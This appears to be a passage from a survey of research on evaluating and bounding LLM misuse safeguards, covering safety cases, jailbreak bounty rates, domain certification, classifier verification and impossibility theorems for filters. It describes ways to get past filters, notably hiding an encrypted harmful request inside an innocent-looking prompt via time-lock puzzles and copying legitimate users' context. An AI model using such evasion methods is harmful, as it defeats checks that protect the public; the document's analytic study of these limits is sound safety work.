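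Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted refusals by the guardrail separately from refusals by the model. With the same defence, models, requests and judge, the guardrail accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of refusals, depending on test details that a results table would not normally show. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found a similar problem with biology assistants, where the provider's own safeguards accounted for all the apparent benefit of two added controls. It recommends evaluating the whole route by which users reach a model.

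### From test effort to real risk

Researchers disagree about what evidence could show that little harm remains. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a safeguard's own score cannot show this. For example, in the three rows with 500 refusals each, the filter's output is the same whether it releases no harmful exchanges or 300.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, an earlier paper by the three and a co-author, concerns requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. If an attacker can copy everything a legitimate user would write, the filter receives the same text from both and must treat them alike. A filter that answers 90% of such requests from researchers will also answer 90% of the attackers who copy them. The paper suggests adding credentials that are hard to copy and that predict how somebody will use the answer. The argument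 is weaker for detailed weapons instructions, which a filter can refuse to almost everyone with little loss to legitimate users.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a safety case that uses evidence from outside the filter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", along with estimates of what the AI can do and who might misuse it, to calculate how much the safeguards reduce real misuse.

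*R-BED* (2026) writes the expected harm from misuse as a product of three factors:

P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × average severity of a success

Red-teaming helps estimate only the middle factor. *R-BED* notes that the first factor changes in response to the system and its safeguards, so a result holds only for the version and the amount of effort tested.

Anthropic's contest shows how uncertain even the middle factor is. Suppose 100 people as capable as the testers each spend 20 hours attacking the production system. At one discovery per 1,736 hours, they would find 1.15 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 68% chance of finding at least one. Across the Poisson interval for the discovery rate, that chance ranges from 3% to 99.8%. If the first person to succeed publishes the method, the other 99 can reuse it instead of spending 20 hours searching.

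*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the paper behind the Institute's proposal, calls its uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The researchers think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn against relying on conclusions that depend heavily on its details. One remedy is to make cautious assumptions, but overly cautious ones would cause false alarms and burden developers.

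The proposal also allows developers to test safeguards separately and combine the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment suggests that this can make the combined safeguards look safer than they are, so a developer would also need to attack the whole system. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that current evaluations focus on the model and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release.

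Because attackers learn and share methods, the Institute wants developers to keep measuring risk during deployment, for example with a standing reward for new jailbreaks, and to strengthen the safeguards if the estimated risk rises too far. Faster fixes reduce the total harm. If a published attack draws 50 successful harmful requests a day, fixing it in two days results in about 100 harmful answers, while taking 30 days results in 1,500.

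## Limits that hold for every prompt

Guarantees based on sampling apply only to prompts from the same source as the sample, and red-teaming finds only the attacks that testers think of. An attacker can try other prompts. Some researchers have therefore looked for limits that hold for every possible prompt, while others have tried to prove that filters can't provide such limits.

### Comparing two models

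Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proved a limit of this kind for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model to the main one. Developers train the guide from scratch on permitted text alone, so it gives most other text a very low probability. The system handles each prompt x in three steps:

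1. The main model writes a reply y of n tokens, which has probability L(y|x).
2. The guide calculates its own probability for the same reply, G(y), without seeing the prompt.
3. The system releases the reply if L(y|x) ≤ cⁿ · G(y). Otherwise it starts again, and after T failed tries it declines to answer.

The constant c sets how many times likelier, per token, a reply may be under the main model than under the guide.

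The proof is short. On any one try, the main model writes y with probability L(y|x). If that is more than cⁿ · G(y), the system never releases y for this prompt. If it is less, the chance of releasing y on that try is also less than cⁿ · G(y). Over T tries, the chances add up to at most

T · cⁿ · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so the limit holds whatever the attacker writes.

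Suppose c = 4 and T = 1, and consider two replies of 20 tokens each.

| | Permitted reply | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
| Decision | release | block |
| Limit for any prompt | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻²⁸ |

Making the main model more likely to write the off-topic reply doesn't help the attacker. A prompt that orders the model to repeat the reply word for word might raise its probability to 0.99 per token, but the ratio would then be 99 and the system would still block it. The attacker's best option is a prompt that makes the reply just unlikely enough to pass, at a probability of 0.04 per token, or 10⁻²⁸ for the whole reply.

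The same rule blocks good answers that the prompt almost determines. If a correct medical answer has a probability of 0.9 per token under the main model and 0.05 under the guide, the ratio is 18 and the user gets no answer.

### The cost in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. Their guides had 34 to 184 million parameters, and the main models had about 2 billion or 8 billion. With c set so that the system rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the off-topic texts in each test had a limit below 1 in 10 billion.

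For medical questions, the limit on the median off-topic answer from a dataset was about 24 orders of magnitude below the main model's probability of giving that answer to an ordinary question. When the main model wrote the off-topic answers itself, the limit on the median answer was even further below the ordinary probability, but for a tenth of the answers the limit was at least 100 million times higher than that probability.

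Stricter limits cost more good answers. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, the scores were:

| Highest limit on any listed off-topic answer | Score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The strictest setting therefore lost about 35% of the correct answers. To score a point, the main model had to choose correctly between yes, no and maybe, and the system had to accept the dataset's written answer to the same question. The scores do not directly measure answers that the chatbot would write.

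For most settings, allowing five tries roughly halved the share of permitted answers that were rejected. It raises the limit only fivefold.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate limits each output separately, but a harmful message can have very many wordings. Adding up the limits for all harmful replies of n tokens gives T · cⁿ · G(H), where G(H) is the total probability the guide assigns to them. In the example, cⁿ is about 1.1 trillion, so G(H) would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁷ to keep the total below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ harmless samples from the guide.

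Emde and colleagues instead certify a limit for each response on a finite list of off-topic responses and report the highest. For an example operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one listed response a year, they recommend a limit of about 1 in a billion. At 315 million requests a year, that limit allows any one listed response about once every three years. But if the list had 1,000 responses, all at the limit, attackers could in principle obtain about 315 listed responses a year.

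The guide's rating of a reply also doesn't depend on the question. The researchers note that "Once a year" is a good answer about filing tax reports but a bad one about taking showers, and that a small guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In a medical chatbot, a dangerous dose can read almost exactly like a safe one, so both would have nearly the same limit. The certificate can't stop such a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, though it can stop explanations of tax fraud. It would help a general assistant even less, because the assistant's permitted text covers chemistry, computer security and most other subjects in which harm arises.

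### Drawing a box around known harm

*Beyond Red-Teaming* describes an attempt to verify the classifier instead of the generator. The classifiers it covers turn each text into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and then calculate a score:

σ(Σ wᵢhᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights wᵢ and the constant b are fixed after training. The researchers collected the hidden states of known harmful examples, drew a box around them and checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

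They needed to check only one corner of the box. The score rises with the sum, so it is lowest where each hᵢ with a positive weight takes its smallest value in the box and each hᵢ with a negative weight takes its largest. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1. Harmful examples at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) score 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.5 catches all three. The box around them also includes the corner (1, 2), which scores 0.27, so the box fails even though no known example is at that corner. The researchers rotated their boxes to fit the data more closely, but a box in hundreds or thousands of dimensions still contains a lot of space with no examples.

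Three classifiers were trained, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the boxes were built from 10,000 toxic exchanges. Every arrangement of boxes had a gap. Empty corners were only part of the reason, because some of the known examples scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, while the thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. Any box that contains a missed example must fail, so running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed these gaps without a proof.

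The stricter thresholds had caught all 100 harmful examples used to set them but missed some of the 10,000. Some misses would not matter for a filter on outputs. In one published case, the user writes a string of sexist remarks, but the reply is a bland sentence about news articles.

The researchers also fitted bell curves to the hidden states and calculated what fraction of the fitted distribution scored above the threshold. The table compares those fractions with each classifier's performance on 100 harmful test examples, at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms.

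| Classifier | Test examples caught | Share of fitted distribution caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% |

The classifier that caught every example has a lower fitted share than the one that missed 15, so the last column probably depends as much on the fit of the curves as on the classifiers. BERT's fitted share rises to 100% at its stricter threshold, although at least one known harmful example scores below that threshold.

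Even a box without gaps would not guarantee that the classifier catches new harmful prompts, because they can fall outside it. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the harmful examples held back for testing, and several smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most. GPT-2's box contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless examples. Kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 examples, such as help with weapons, have no box. The proof also starts at the hidden state, so it can't show which hidden state a reworded prompt would produce.

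### Prompts that hide a puzzle

Other researchers have proved limits on what filters can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that for some language models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A well-known candidate is to calculate

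r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r t times in a row, while somebody who knows them can shrink the exponent first. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so the exponent 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous numbers.

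An attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random bits, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The language model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. If it accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it also accepts about 99% of these disguised prompts.

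Deployed systems meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Filters usually run much faster than the model they protect, and users send many kinds of innocent prompts, which the attack needs as cover. But the theorem covers only filters that read the prompt without access to the model's internals. It doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, which reads those internals, or a filter on replies, which would have access to any harmful instructions the model wrote in plain text.

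The model must also be built to decode such prompts, and nothing suggests that deployed models are. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. A simpler version of the problem is already plausible, since a model may be able to decode a cipher that its filter can't.

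A second theorem covers filters on outputs, including filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that an output's harm depends on a hidden message that no efficient filter can recover. This assumption could hold for an output whose harm appears only in its consequences, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, but it doesn't hold for weapons instructions written in plain language, because a filter can read whatever the user can.

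### Do harmful rates level off?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that for each q, no filter limited to q model queries per prompt can push the harmful rate below some positive constant. They assume that safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, which is reasonable for training that only shifts a model's probabilities.

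The conclusion is false as stated, because a filter that always returns the same refusal needs no queries and releases no harmful output. The argument needs another condition, such as requiring the filter to release one of the q outputs it samples. Harm is then unavoidable when all q outputs are harmful, which has probability π^q if the samples are independent. With a base rate π of 10% and q = 16 samples, that probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion. Deployed filters can refuse, so they don't meet this condition.

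Two supporting theorems have similar gaps. The first assumes that a secret key determines which outputs are harmful, so no efficient filter can recognise them. It measures the filter's distance from an ideal one. That distance also counts good answers lost, so it can be large even when no harmful output gets through. The second theorem covers filters that learn only through averages over many outputs, while deployed filters read each output in full. Its minimum rate is proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful class and m is the number of queries, so doubling the queries halves the minimum rate.

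In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the simplest filter samples several answers to an adversarial prompt and releases the one with the lowest risk score, based on keywords. The harmful rates were:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

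The paper describes all these rates as levelling off above zero, but this description fits the smallest model much better than the largest. For the largest model, the first sixteenfold increase in queries halved the rate. The next fourfold increase lowered it from 12% to 9%, close to the 8.5% expected if it had kept falling at the same pace.

The researchers also used keyword rules to classify answers as harmful. If these rules wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers, the largest model would appear to have a 9% harmful rate even if it released no harmful answers. The researchers caution that their results are not definitive lower bounds for all safety systems.

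### When the text is the same

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* argues that a filter must treat attackers like the legitimate users they copy. The argument doesn't depend on cryptography. It applies when the same answer can help both a professional and an attacker, the safeguard has to decide before anyone uses the answer, and the attacker can copy all the evidence the safeguard sees, including the conversation so far.

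Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send a certain request are attackers. Then 1 in 1,000 of the released answers goes to an attacker no matter how often the filter releases one, so the residual rate for that request is fixed. Releasing fewer answers lowers the pass-through rate, but it denies the same share of answers to legitimate users as to attackers. The paper calls this a trilemma, in which a system can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access.

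A filter on an anonymous chatbot meets all three conditions for many questions about security or biology, though not for requests with almost no legitimate use. Asking for a credential, as the paper suggests, makes it harder for attackers to copy legitimate users. If 95% of legitimate users and 1% of attackers have the credential, answering only people who have it serves those shares of each group. The attackers' share reaches zero only if none of them can obtain or borrow a credential.

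### Whether a small rate is enough

An operator may reply that the harmful rate need not be exactly zero. Blood services accept a small estimated risk of releasing HIV-infected blood. This is a good answer to Dutt and colleagues. Their general result shows only that the minimum rate is above zero, so it could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. They also state that they do not consider existing systems inevitably unsafe.

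The reply is weaker against the other two arguments, because hidden or copied requests could get through nearly as often as innocent ones. The harmful rate across all traffic would then stay small only while few people used the method. If 1 request in a million used it and the filter passed 90% of those, the harmful rate would be 0.9 in a million. If the method spread to 1 request in 1,000, the rate would rise to 900 in a million with the same filter and threshold.

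The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm a single output can do. At ten requests a second, a pass-through rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 3,150 harmful outputs a year. An operator might tolerate that many insults, but even one set of working weapons instructions could be too many.
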